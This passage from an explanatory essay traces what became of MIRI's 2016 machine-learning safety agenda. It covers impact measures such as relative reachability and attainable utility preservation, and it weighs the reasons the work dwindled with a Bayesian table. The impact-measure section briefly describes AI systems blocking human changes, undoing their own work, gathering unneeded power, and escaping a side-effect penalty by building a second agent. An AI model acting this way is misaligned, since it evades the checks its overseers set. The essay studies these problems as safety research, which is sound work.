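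Work closely related to at least two of the eight problems continued at MIRI under other headings after the agenda's authors had left. Taylor and colleagues had treated corrigibility, or making a system accept correction, as part of averting instrumental incentives. MIRI's review lists a paper on corrigibility by Ryan Carey, who had joined the machine learning team in 2016, but places it under robust delegation, the new name for Vingean reflection. Demski's work on how a system could keep pointing at what people value appears under the same heading.

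Both explanations came up in a 2020 forum discussion. One user had written that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had been on its machine learning agenda, apparently based on the original announcement. Another replied that MIRI had never done much of that work because the key researchers had left, but warned that this was third-hand information. Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's research communications, agreed. Citing Taylor's post, he added that MIRI's researchers still looked at the problems now and then but mostly hadn't found them tractable enough to justify a heavy focus.

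Bensinger evidently saw no conflict between the two explanations. But his comment adds less evidence than it seems to, because he was pointing to what Taylor had written about tractability three years earlier and confirming the departures MIRI had announced in 2017.

### Who took up the problems

Outside work on this agenda's problems is hard to attribute to MIRI, because several of them had another source. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had listed five practical problems a month before MIRI announced its agenda. MIRI's launch post matched four of its own eight problems, at least roughly, with problems on that list: impact measures with side effects, informed oversight with scalable oversight, ambiguity identification with coping with unfamiliar data, and environmental goals with reward hacking. Christiano co-authored the earlier paper, and conversations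 with him had inspired some of Taylor's topics.

Researchers did read both MIRI's machine learning agenda and the paper by Amodei and colleagues. Mallah (2017) drew heavily on them in a map of AI safety research that he last edited in January 2017. Taylor and Victoria Krakovna gave him feedback on the map, and Krakovna later led some of the best-known work on impact measures.

An impact measure subtracts a penalty from a system's reward for the task:

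total reward = task reward − λ × impact

The number λ sets how much weight the system gives to side effects. Impact is hard to define. If it means any difference from the starting state, the system has a reason to stop other people from changing things. If it means any difference from what would have happened had the system done nothing, the system can have a reason to undo its own work. For example, after a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, the easiest way to reduce its measured impact is to put the vase back on the belt.

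In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that the robot gains nothing by undoing its own good work. They measured impact by how many situations the action makes unreachable. Breaking a vase scores badly because no later action can restore it.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related measure in 2019, called attainable utility preservation. It gives the system a set of extra goals and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

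impact = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is how much of extra goal *i* the system could expect to achieve afterwards. If knocking over the vase cuts one of these values from 0.9 to 0.4 and leaves the others unchanged, the impact is 0.5. With λ set to 2, the robot will take that shortcut only if it gains more than one point of reward. Because the penalty counts gains as well as losses, it also discourages a system from gathering power it doesn't need. This is similar to the last of Taylor's eight problems.

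In 2020 Turner and others tested the method in SafeLife, a set of game worlds in which an agent can easily wreck its surroundings. By preserving its ability to pursue just one randomly generated goal, the agent avoided many side effects and still did its task. The same year Stuart Armstrong described a serious weakness: an agent might escape the penalty by building a second agent to act for it.

People outside MIRI made real progress on one of the eight problems within three years of the exits, using methods that were available in 2017. They had some contact with MIRI, since Hadfield-Menell had spoken at a MIRI event in 2016. They worked on small artificial worlds and came nowhere near a guarantee of zero significant mistakes. Their success fits Taylor's diagnosis fairly well, because they ran experiments and accepted partial solutions. It doesn't show that MIRI's theorists would have made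 progress had they stayed.

By the mid-2020s Krakovna and Turner had both moved on to other alignment research. Finding out whether impact measures then declined would require applying the same tests again, starting with a count of work on side effects from 2021 to 2026.

Researchers were still working on at least two of the other problems in the past two years. The debate research of 2025 and 2026 addresses informed oversight, though Christiano worked on that problem before Taylor did. In 2025, Arb Research still listed work on mild optimisation, which includes quantilization.

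### Weighing the evidence

Bayesian weighing is a way to combine evidence that points in different directions. It starts with the odds between two explanations before looking at the evidence, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each item:

final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

This table compares two explanations for why the work dwindled. One is that it had lost promise and would have dwindled even if Taylor and LaVictoire had stayed at MIRI. The other is that it dwindled because they left, and would have continued if they had stayed. A ratio above 1 favours lost promise, and a ratio below 1 favours departure. The percentages are judgements, and a reader who knows the people involved might choose quite different ones.

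| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if promise was lost | Chance of seeing it if the exits were to blame | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor drifted away before she left MIRI | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Taylor and MIRI called the problems hard to make progress on | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| MIRI didn't assign its new hires to the agenda | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| MIRI named the exits as a reason | 40% | 80% | 1/2 |
| Outsiders later worked on the problems | 60% | 90% | 2/3 |

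The drift gets the largest ratio because a leader with a promising agenda would usually work on it. The statements about tractability get only 2, since people who have dropped a project for any reason tend to describe it as difficult. The hires count for little because they had their own interests. The ratio for the organisation's own explanation is no lower than 1/2, because an organisation that had lost faith in the work might still blame the exits out of tact. Outsiders' work doesn't count for more, since they can take up a problem with methods the original team would never have used.

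Multiplying the ratios gives:

4 × 2 × 1.5 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 4

If the two explanations start out equally likely, the final odds are 4 to 1 in favor of lost promise, a probability of 80%.

Multiplying is valid only if each item would be just as informative to someone who already knew the others. The statements about tractability are far from meeting this condition. Bensinger cited Taylor, and MIRI's review described work she had led, so they count as one item. Counting Taylor's post, the review and Bensinger's comment separately would raise the factor from 2 to 8 and the answer to 94%. The statements about the exits also come from one source. Counting MIRI's announcement, its remark about the budget and Bensinger's agreement separately would lower the factor from 1/2 to 1/8 and the answer to 50%.

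The drift matters most because the other four ratios multiply to exactly 1, so without it the evidence is evenly balanced. But its ratio is also one of the most debatable. Taylor's first detour was a paper that she probably had to finish, and a person can drift from a good agenda because something more exciting turns up. Halving the ratio to 2 reduces the probability of lost promise to 67%. Knowing what LaVictoire, Critch and Carey were doing between September 2016 and June 2017 would help a great deal. If they were working steadily on the eight problems until the exits, Taylor's drift would be evidence about her rather than the agenda, and its ratio might be close to 1.

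The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who started out thinking departure was three times as likely as lost promise would end up giving lost promise a 57% probability, and someone who started out thinking the reverse would end up at 92%.

The calculation also leaves out a third explanation, that the work stopped only because the problems looked hard and the people who cared most about them had left. MIRI had plenty of money in 2017, so it could have hired people to replace Taylor and LaVictoire if the problems had looked tractable. If the two had stayed and wanted to continue, MIRI might have let them despite slow progress. This explanation is close to what Bensinger seems to have believed, and it accounts for the evidence at least as well as lost promise alone. If all three explanations start out equally likely, and the third fits the evidence as well as lost promise alone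 does, the probabilities are 44% for lost promise alone, 44% for both causes together and 11% for the departures alone.
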